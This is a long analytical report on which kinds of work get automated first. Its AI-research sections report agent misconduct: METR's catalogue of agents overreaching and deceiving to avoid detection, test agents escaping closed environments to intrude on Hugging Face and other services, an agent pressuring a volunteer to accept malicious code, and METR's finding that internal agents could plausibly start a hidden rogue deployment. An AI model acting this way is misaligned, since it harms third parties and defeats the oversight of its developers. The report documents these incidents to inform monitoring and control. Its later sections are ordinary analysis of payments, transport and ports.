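Some forecasters expect developers to automate AI research ahead of most other work because better agents could speed up the research that produces still better agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one improvement takes 12 months and each later improvement of the same size takes 70 percent as long as the one before. Any number of improvements would then fit within 40 months, since 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40. If each instead took 10 percent longer than the one before, because good ideas became harder to find or experiments needed more computing, progress would slow down despite the help from AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict the faster outcome, with many years of progress compressed into months.

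Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this emphasis in a March 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expected automating ordinary jobs to create much more economic value than automating research and development, which accounts for only a modest part of economic growth. They also argued that a researcher's job takes many skills besides abstract reasoning, so an AI system that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too. They expected a shortage of computing for experiments to limit what many automated AI researchers could achieve. Both later helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy, so they have a commercial interest in their forecast.

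Events since then have supported the forecasters on timing. AI research sped up early, without full automation. Even people who expected some acceleration underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The argument about skills has held up better. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw signs that this could change soon. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026, six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, were tested on real tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

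The evidence on whether computing power limits the acceleration is mixed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a shortage of chips has not prevented a substantial speed-up. But developers have kept adding chips, and nobody has tested how much agents could achieve with a fixed supply. Anthropic also withheld METR's details on bottlenecks from publication.

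Revenue gives some support to Erdil and Barnett's view of where the value lies. Willison (2026) cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Nearly all of this revenue comes from outside the companies. But it excludes the value of a developer's own faster research, and much of the outside use is also software work. The combined $105 billion is only about a tenth of one percent of world output, so broad automation is still at an early stage.

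Erdil and Barnett may therefore be right about where most of the value will come from, even though AI research was automated unusually early. Under the adoption condition, a small niche with very expensive labour can be automated first and still account for little of the total saving.

### METR's 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a catalogue of cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It listed 44, which came from three kinds of source:

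- METR's own tests of models that developers shared with it (18 cases);
- public documents (24 cases, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post);
- companies that shared cases anonymously (2 cases).

METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The scales are based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and a Claude model places each case within its tier. The agent showed both overreach and deception in 25 cases, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of these cases.

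The catalogue shows what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but not how often. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the most interesting. Anthropic's reports supplied almost half of the cases, perhaps only because Anthropic published more detail than other developers. METR also warns that companies may have missed more severe incidents or kept them private.

### Security tests that reached real systems

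Developers test how well their models can attack computer systems because they need to know what criminals could do with those models. In the summer of 2026, agents in several of these tests took unauthorised action against real systems. In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder in July. OpenAI confirmed that the intruder was a group of its own models under test.

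| Test | How agents came to have internet access | Scale | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | They broke out of a closed environment | About 17,600 actions in four and a half days | Intrusions at Hugging Face and four other services |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | A set-up error | 6 of 141,006 runs | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
| UK AI Security Institute, disclosed in August | The testers allowed it | 10 of 122 runs | No evidence of harm |
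| Meta, disclosed in August | A set-up error by an outside tester | Not reported | Intrusion at another company |

The figures come from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Fortune (2026), Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office.

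Unauthorised actions occurred in 8 percent of the British institute's runs and about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. These rates can't be compared directly, because the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to see the models' full abilities, while Anthropic's total covers a much larger collection of evaluation runs. Scientific American reports 19 unauthorised actions in the British test and IST reports 17, but both attribute all but two to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

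In the most serious British case, an agent tried to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, and the volunteer refused. In one of Anthropic's cases, software that Mythos 5 published during an exercise ran on 15 systems belonging to people with no connection to the test. The prompt had described a simulation without internet access. The model wrote in its reasoning that the action would be an attack if the systems were real, but then concluded that they were staged.

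Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind these cases, since the testers had asked the agents to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Both points are well supported, since people made the access possible, but some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

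A test environment that contained earlier models may also fail to contain a better one, even if nobody has changed the environment. OpenAI said that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Monitoring takes staff time, which developers save when they leave agents to run alone.

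### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Fortune reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs of one kind of training were still on hold.

The other pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access and used a public chatbot service. 吴 (2026) reports in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff began reviewing the case three minutes later. They ended the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the earlier one, but still paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

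During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent agent saves labour because it needs less help, but it also has more chances to try something nobody approved.

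OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but it doesn't include the time before a person or system gives the order. In September, most of the delay came after the alarm, which was raised quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI also monitors all internal use of models with tools.

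These measures cover only one developer. In October, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses three times during tests involving another company, Trajectory Labs.

### Few users, high stakes

AI developers' own agents probably take far fewer actions than their customers' agents, but they could still pose more risk overall because each serious error could do much more harm. These internal agents may work on the code, training data and safety tests for the next model. If one introduces a flaw that nobody notices, the company may release the flawed model to millions of people. Internal agents may also run on models that have not yet passed the checks required for release.

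METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. METR's catalogue adds that the agents appeared far from able to keep such a group running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low.

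Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed both decisions, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

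Companies can also miss incidents on their own systems. Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed its records in July, although the earliest dated from April. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to notice an intruder because it used AI in its defences, and IST warns that a less prepared organisation could have suffered more damage. Anthropic now plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

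## AI agents that handle payments and customers

Customer service and payments already run on computers. Customers type into a chat window or call a phone line, and banks move money when they receive a valid instruction. An AI agent can use the same channels with little new infrastructure. The two differ mainly in how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong answer about a parcel may lead to a second call, while a payment to the wrong account can be large and impossible to recover.

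### Requests an agent can settle

A customer-service agent identifies the customer's request, looks up the order or account through the company's software and applies the company's written policy. Companies usually let it complete common requests where a mistake would cost little to correct, such as changing a delivery date or refunding a small purchase. It passes the conversation to a person if the customer asks for one, if the request exceeds its permissions or if it keeps failing. Some companies send fraud reports straight to staff. In a survey Stein cites of organisations using agents of all kinds, 68 percent restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in.

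*Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent. The saving is smaller than that gap, because a person still has to take the calls the agent can't finish. In an invented example, the agent costs 10 cents a call and settles half of them. If a person costs $6 a call, the average cost falls to $3.10, a saving of $2.90. If a person costs $2, the saving is only 90 cents. If 2 percent of calls also end in a mistake that a person would have avoided, and each mistake costs the company $100, the average call costs $2 more. The company with $6 calls still saves 90 cents a call, but the one with $2 calls loses $1.10.

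Companies can easily overestimate how many requests an agent resolves. If they count a request as resolved whenever the customer doesn't ask for a person, they include customers who gave up and customers who will call again.

### Adoption and call centre jobs

Customer service is close behind software in adopting agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries from May and June 2026. Nine percent said their organisations were scaling up agents in service operations, a category that includes customer service. The figure was 12 percent for IT, 10 percent for software engineering and 5 percent for strategy and corporate finance. The gap between service and software is too small to mean much in a survey of this size. The lower figure for finance is weak evidence about payments, because corporate finance is mostly planning and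 accounting.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after growing in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries, as the adoption condition would predict, because replacing a well-paid worker saves more money.

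Call centres stalled or shrank while other office work in the same middle-income countries kept growing, so a general slump is unlikely to explain the decline, though the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. Operators also expect savings from AI. The call centre company TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of its rival TaskUs has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

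The Philippines seems to contradict this. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that call centre employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Most of that period came before the global peak, so the doubling is weak evidence about the years since. However, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) described Philippine outsourcing as still growing in August 2026.

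Both trends can be real if work is moving to cheaper countries while the total shrinks. AI may help it move. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. Other economists argue that cheaper service will increase demand for it, and therefore for workers. Demand may be growing this way in the Philippines, but so far not enough to stop the worldwide decline that Revelio Labs measured.

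### Companies that brought people back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant.

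The bot may have answered many calls without making 45 people unnecessary, because the remaining calls can be longer or arrive all at once. CIO Dive reports that the bank hired its first chief AI officer in early 2026 to expand its use of AI with customers and staff.

The Swedish payments company Klarna also changed course. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 people. A year later its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant for routine requests. Both companies ended up with the partial automation that Li and colleagues' model predicts, although Klarna did so only after learning what customers disliked.

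### Air Canada's bereavement fare

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to attend a grandmother's funeral and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel.

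Air Canada offered a C$200 voucher, which Moffatt declined. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may have been much simpler than a modern agent. The ruling still matters for agents because it made the company responsible for the chatbot's answer, just as it is for the rest of its website. But few passengers would go to a tribunal over several hundred dollars. If 1,000 people received the same wrong answer and only ten won their cases, the airline would pay about C$8,000 for errors that cost passengers C$650,000. Liability would then give the airline little reason to fix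 the chatbot.

### What the count of payment tools measures

Developers are publishing many tools that let agents make payments. In the study of 177,436 agent tools, Stein found that the number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026. The full paper gives a starting figure of 47 and a total of 1,578 by February 2026. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be impossible to reverse.

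Over 13 months, the number of payment tools rose 34-fold and the number of public agent tools of all kinds rose 36-fold. Payment tools therefore seem to have grown at about the same rate as agent tools overall.

A published tool may have no users. Stein included any GitHub project with at least one star, which could include payment servers that a developer tested briefly and abandoned. Business, finance and customer-service tools made up 18 percent of all the tools but only about 5 percent of server downloads, and Stein warns that even the downloads may mostly reflect developers' experiments. The classification is also imperfect, since human checkers agreed with the AI model's labels for payment tools 83 percent of the time.

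The count also misses some payments. Banks and shops can build private connections that never appear on a public site, and an agent that controls a web browser can fill in an ordinary checkout page without any payment tool.

Stein found that high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the general pattern across occupations predicts. This is weak evidence that finance is unusual, because that pattern explains only about 3 percent of the variation between occupations.

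### Agents that pay and trade

Some agents make payments. Brave New Coin's *AI Agents and Crypto Wallets* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a tool that lets models such as ChatGPT and Claude create wallets and send money. Nearly 500,000 transactions went through x402, a payment protocol for agents, in one week that month. The article describes this as a 10,000 percent increase, which would mean a starting point of only about 5,000. It doesn't give the amount of money moved or the purpose of the payments, so most of the transactions could have been tests or speculation.

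Regulated firms are much more cautious. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. The 105 firms that answered the detailed questions reported these uses of agents:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
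| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. The survey also found that, within the same industry, agents were more common in customer service than in payments. Sixteen percent of the firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34 percent did or planned to within a year. No more than 9 percent used or planned to use them for making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers. The more serious consequences of errors probably explain part of this gap, and regulation may explain some of it too.

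AI agents may also have less labour to save here. Banks have long used ordinary software, which is cheap and predictable, to make scheduled payments and execute trades. An AI agent adds something only where someone has to decide what to buy or whom to pay, and large firms have kept those decisions for people. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

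A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, had very different results. It found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive, which implies that about 58 percent of all the firms had autonomous agents. "Autonomous" may mean different things in the two surveys, since an agent that acts within fixed rules could count as autonomous in only one of them.

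### A theft and a trading loss

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrencies on the social network X and has its own wallet. In March 2025 an attacker got into its operators' control panel and queued two replies, which made the agent send the attacker 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The money came from the agent's wallet, so the project bore the loss. No bank handled the transfer, and nobody could cancel it.

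The operators said the attacker had broken into the control panel rather than tricked the AI model. Better judgement by the model might not have helped, because the instructions came through a channel it was supposed to trust. A limit on each transfer, or a delay before large ones, would have reduced the loss whatever the cause.

Losses in conventional finance can be far larger. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. Old code on that server repeatedly sent orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, found that Knight sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, and lost more than $460 million. Knight's shareholders bore the loss, and the firm survived by selling most of itself to a group of investors for $400 million.

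Knight's case shows how much an automated system with direct access to a market can lose, although its program was not an AI agent. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Air Canada would have to make more than 700,000 payments like the one to Moffatt to match Knight's total loss.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy shoes for less than $100 and it buys a pair for $180. The shop received a valid payment, and the shopper had let the agent use the card. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The bank therefore has little basis for deciding whether to refund the money.

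EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is working on a way to pass that information along, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). If the card issuer could see the $100 limit, it could reject the payment before the shoes were sold. This complementary infrastructure would make agents safer and easier to use. It wouldn't help if the shopper's instruction was vague, or if the agent bought the wrong shoes for $90.

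In March 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider whether agent payments required changes to regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). By October it was planning a framework for agents' identity and authority. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a review for the FCA argues that consumers must be able to give agents limited authority that they can withdraw and others can verify.

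Under the FCA's November guidance, regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents at all, and what liability they would take on. A cautious bank may decide to refuse these payments.

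Rules that protect customers can therefore delay adoption by banks. Under existing British rules for certain payment scams, the sending and receiving firms each pay half of the customer's loss, up to a total of £85,000. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, warns that a similar rule for agents could expose payment firms to large total losses, because agents can authorise payments so quickly. If a faulty update made agents misdirect £2,000 from each of 10,000 customers, the loss would be £20 million, split equally between the sending and receiving firms. Leaving the loss with customers would protect the banks, but fewer people would then trust an agent with their money. Freshfields suggests that firms use contracts to share the risk with the agents' developers.

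### Pricing agent losses

Insurance could make adoption possible where a rare loss would otherwise be too large for one firm to bear, because it replaces part of an uncertain accident cost with a known premium. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds the sum of the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining uninsured risk.

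Their premium has two parts:

P = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases

The first part covers the average claim plus a margin, θ. The second part adds a charge for the chance of a very large claim, weighted by λ.

In an invented example, an agent saves a firm $1,500 of labour on each job but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50,000 loss, which insurance covers in full. The expected loss is $500 per job. The worst 5 percent of jobs have an average loss of $10,000, because one in five of them causes the $50,000 loss. With θ at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, the premium is 1.2 × $500 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $1,100, so the firm gains $400 per job. If a $200 human review prevents four-fifths of the losses, the premium falls to $220 and the firm gains $1,080 after paying for the review. Insurance can therefore give firms a reason to keep a human check, as long as the insurer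 lowers the premium for it.

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should set the premium for each job based on the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions, because a model that is harmless in a test system can cause ruinous losses in a financial one. In their simulation, charging everyone the same premium made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while financial users received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Flat pricing would therefore encourage customers to use agents where errors cost the most.

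The risk score depends most on whether an action can be undone. Removing this factor lowered the rank correlation used to test the score from 0.948 to 0.751. Removing the scale of the possible damage or the uncertainty about an action caused smaller drops. By this standard, a cryptocurrency transfer should cost more to insure than a card payment of the same size that the bank can reverse.

No insurer has published a history of claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues calculated losses from their own rules and a simulated set of customers. Their dollar figures are therefore not forecasts. They report that pricing by job cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but they measured that error against losses their own rules had produced. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules' plausibility but can't replace real claims. They also tested controls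 on 1,000 records of real coding agents' actions, and found that stepping in when the expected saving justified it cut the average of the worst losses by 72 percent, though those losses were also estimates.

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from many customers can then pay for the few who have accidents. A fault in a widely used model could cause losses for all of an insurer's customers at once. Suppose the average loss per customer is $100 in a normal year and $10,000 in a year with such a fault, and the chance of a fault is 1 percent a year. The expected loss is $199 per customer, but the standard deviation of the insurer's average loss stays near $985, even with a million customers. Xu and colleagues therefore expect that insuring such losses will require limits on cover, reinsurance or government support.

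British financial firms already depend on a few suppliers. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. According to 凤凰网, only 24 percent of firms said they understood their outside AI systems in depth, while 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous systems could amplify market swings as their use spreads in payments and trading (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Agents that respond to the same information might all sell at once, and a spending limit on each agent would not prevent that.

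## How well labour cost, infrastructure and task structure explain the order

Neither wages nor control of the site is enough to explain what companies automate first. Wages alone would have put lettuce harvesting long before tractor steering, and farms control their sites but run fewer driverless machines than mines do. The table lists the three factors with the cost of an error and the state of adoption in 2026.

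| Niche | Labour cost share | Who controls the infrastructure | Task structure | Cost of an error | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine haulage | High, with about five drivers per truck | The mining company | A few trips, repeated day and night | Damaged trucks, sometimes an injury | Over 5,000 trucks, some only ready for driverless work |
| Farming | Low for tillage, very high for lettuce | The farmer, except on public roads | Tillage is easy to redo, picking is delicate | A badly worked strip or bruised fruit, possibly an injury | A few hundred driverless tractors, while people still pick strawberries |
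| Long-haul trucking | 44% | Governments | Uniform on the highway, varied at each end | Possibly several deaths | About 40 trucks with nobody in the cab |
| Merchant shipping | 7% to 17% | Ports and governments | Ten groups of tasks, many of them physical | Possibly a whole ship and its cargo | Some ships navigate by themselves but carry crews |
| Software work | High | The employer and its hosting companies | Quick to test and usually easy to undo | Usually some rework, occasionally a deleted database | Routine at many companies |
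| AI research | Very high pay, but computing is also expensive | The developer | Code is easy to test, choosing a question is not | A flawed model or an intrusion | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August |
| Customer service and payments | High for calls, low for scheduled payments | Companies, banks and card networks | Common requests are simple, some payments are final | A small refund or a very large loss | Common in service, rare in payments |

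No single factor explains the order in which the niches are automated. Task structure alone explains it no better than wages or ownership do. For example, steering across an open ocean is simple, but ships still have crews.

### Comparisons that nearly isolate one factor

Haul trucks and highway trucks differ mainly in who controls the road, but automating a mine truck also saves more wages, and mine trucks move more slowly. Kodiak's two businesses are a better comparison because the same company supplies the driving system for both and hires from much the same labour market. By December 2026, Kodiak had run trucks without drivers on private oilfield roads for two years, but not yet on the highway. Wages can't explain that delay. Speed may explain some of it, although the owner of a private road can also choose to keep traffic slow.

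Trucks and ships differ in labour cost share, but they also differ in tasks, since a ship's crew maintains engines and fights fires. Kooij and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of pay by comparing Dutch and Algerian crews. They calculated that automation could be profitable only with the Dutch crew. Although this result doesn't come from observing shipowners' decisions, it is consistent with Norwegian ships being among the first to move an engineer's job ashore.

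Tillage and fruit picking both take place on private land under a farmer's control, so the comparison mainly tests wages against task structure. Fruit picking has the larger wage bill, but tillage was automated first because it is the easier task. This is the most persuasive of the three comparisons because wages alone would suggest the opposite order.

### Metros and an ore railway

Metros seem to contradict this explanation. They have fixed tracks, no cross traffic and usually one owner, and the first driverless line opened in 1981. Yet driverless lines made up only 11 percent of the world's metro length in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2013, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). McMurray (2026) reports in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* that almost every US transit system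 still has an operator on board its trains.

One reason is weak competition. A metro is close to a monopoly, so no rival can take its passengers by running cheaper driverless trains. Workers also resist automation, and a drivers' strike can disrupt travel across a city. Paris had a plan for full automation as early as 1986, but the French magazine Capital reported that managers had an unwritten agreement with the unions to automate only one line at a time.

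The law can slow automation further. Since 1964, American transit agencies that accept federal grants have had to protect their employees from ending up worse off. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explained in a 1976 report that agencies could eliminate jobs only as the people in them retired or left. If 5 percent leave each year, about 60 percent of the jobs still exist after ten years, so an agency pays for the new equipment long before it gets the full savings.

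These reasons are convincing, but metros also have less to gain from automation than their size suggests. At New York City Transit, labour makes up about 60 percent of costs, and about 20 percent of employees work in subway operations. If those employees earn average pay, they account for about 12 percent of costs, and only some of them drive trains. Subway drivers' share of costs is therefore in the same range as that of a ship's crew, because in both cases a few people move a very large load.

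Existing lines are also expensive to convert. Washington's transit authority plans to spend nearly $1 billion on its Red Line, and trains could run without anyone in the cab from 2033 at the earliest. At 5 percent interest, financing $1 billion costs $50 million a year. That would pay 400 operators at an assumed $125,000 each, probably more than one line employs. The plan also includes barriers to keep passengers off the tracks, so wage savings needn't cover the whole cost. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reports that a metro can recover its investment within a decade if it converts a line when the old equipment is due for replacement. The Dawson coal mine postponed driverless trucks for a similar reason.

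New lines help to separate the two explanations because they avoid most conversion costs. Calculated from UITP's totals, driverless lines accounted for about 10 percent of the growth in metro length between 2013 and 2020, and about 31 percent between 2020 and 2023. Most new track was therefore still built for trains with drivers, which suggests that conversion costs are only part of the explanation. However, some of that track extended older lines, and a driverless extension makes little sense if the rest of the line needs a driver.

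Rio Tinto's ore railway in the Pilbara is free of several of these obstacles. It is the largest privately owned rail network in Australia, according to E&MJ's *Rio Tinto completes rollout of AutoHaul rail program*, and connects the company's own mines to its port terminals. Rio Tinto made its first driverless delivery in July 2018 and had the system fully working by June 2019. A controller in Perth, 1,500 kilometres away, sets the route. Computers keep the train to the speed limit and away from other trains, and stop it if a wheel or coupling fails.

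Rio Tinto's driverless train programme cost $940 million, or $4.7 million for each of about 200 locomotives. Driver changes used to stop a train three times on a typical journey and add more than an hour. Because a round trip takes about 40 hours, saving one hour raises capacity by roughly 2.5 percent. If the railway carried 300 million tonnes of ore a year (an assumed round number) and its capacity limited sales, the company could sell about 7.5 million more tonnes a year. Rio Tinto expected no redundancies in 2019, so extra output probably mattered more at first than lower wages.

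Comparing the ore trains with metros doesn't isolate the effect of competition or ownership, because metros carry passengers who may have to evacuate a broken-down train. John Samuelsen, who leads the Transport Workers Union, told McMurray that passengers on a driverless subway would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. Private ownership doesn't keep the public entirely away from the ore trains, which pass through 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

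Accidents can also change the order in which work is automated. In 2009 a collision between two trains on Washington's Red Line killed nine people. Federal investigators blamed poor maintenance of the automatic signalling meant to keep trains apart. The transit authority switched off automatic driving, even though operators had always been on board, and did not begin restoring it until 2024. Its chief executive says the crash "paralyzed" plans for further automation. David King, who studies urban planning at Arizona State University, argues that people forgive failures by private companies more readily than failures by the state. If so, an early accident could delay the automation of a public service for longer than that of a private one.

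### Container terminals

Few container terminals had automated by 2021, although they look like good early candidates. The operator controls a fenced site, dockworkers in rich countries earn good wages, and containers come in standard sizes. *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 study by the International Transport Forum, an OECD body for transport ministers, found little enthusiasm for automation. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports that only 53 terminals had automated any of their work, and that they held about 4 percent of world capacity. Most had automated the yard where containers wait, and none had fully automated the cranes that load ships.

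The study found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The automated ports spent less on labour and more on equipment, so whether they saved money depended on local wages and on how many workers the machines replaced.

It also identified the need for steady work, which the three factors miss. A port can call in fewer dockworkers on a quiet day, but it pays for an automated crane whether or not a ship arrives. Suppose a machine costs $300,000 a year and would save $400,000 in wages if it were always busy. At 70 percent use it saves only $280,000, and the port loses money. The Forum therefore expected automation to suit terminals with guaranteed cargo better than those where containers change ships, whose volumes fluctuate more. Mines rarely have this problem because their trucks have rock to move every day.

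Later evidence has not overturned these findings. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found some form of automation at all ten of the largest American container ports, but only four used automated equipment to move containers. At one port this equipment worked more slowly than conventional machines. Foreign ports had generally automated more, partly because they handled more containers. Decena quotes a warning in GAO's work that any gains at the terminal "will be lost further down the chain" if trucking and warehousing don't speed up too. Rio Tinto can match the speeds of its mine, railway and port because it owns all three, while a terminal operator controls only the terminal.

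*The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) compared 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean. It estimated how efficiently each port used its land and equipment, then tested whether the more automated ports did better. Automation alone did not necessarily help, and the number of containers per ship visit mattered more. The sample was small, however, and an earlier study by Ghiara and Tei had found automation important for productivity. A study for dockworkers' unions found no productivity gain from full automation (International Transport Workers' Federation, *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation*). The unions had an interest in that result, but the Forum had reached much the same conclusion.

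The International Transport Workers' Federation (2025) describes about 7 percent of container ports as highly automated and says the share is rising. That figure can't be compared with the Forum's 4 percent, which is a share of capacity.

In the adoption condition, extra output (Q) can be negative for a year or more while people and machines learn to work together. Hamburg may be an example. Strong (2026) reports in *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput* that the operator HHLA handled 7.7 percent fewer containers there in the first nine months of 2026, and that operating profit in its container business fell by 51.3 percent. HHLA was introducing more automation at the time, but it also faced strikes, bad weather and changes in trade, so nobody can say how much of the fall automation caused.

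### Military users

Armed forces automated some work early even though mistakes could kill. The American Patriot air defence system can identify and fire at targets while its crew only supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it, but the United States and its allies kept using the Patriot.

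One reason is that people may be too slow to respond to an incoming missile. The other is that automation keeps people out of danger, a benefit that labour costs don't include. Suppose a bomb-disposal robot costs $200,000 and spares a soldier a one-in-1,000 chance of death each time it is used. If the army values a life at $10 million, each use is worth $10,000, so the robot pays for itself after 20 uses even if it saves no wages.

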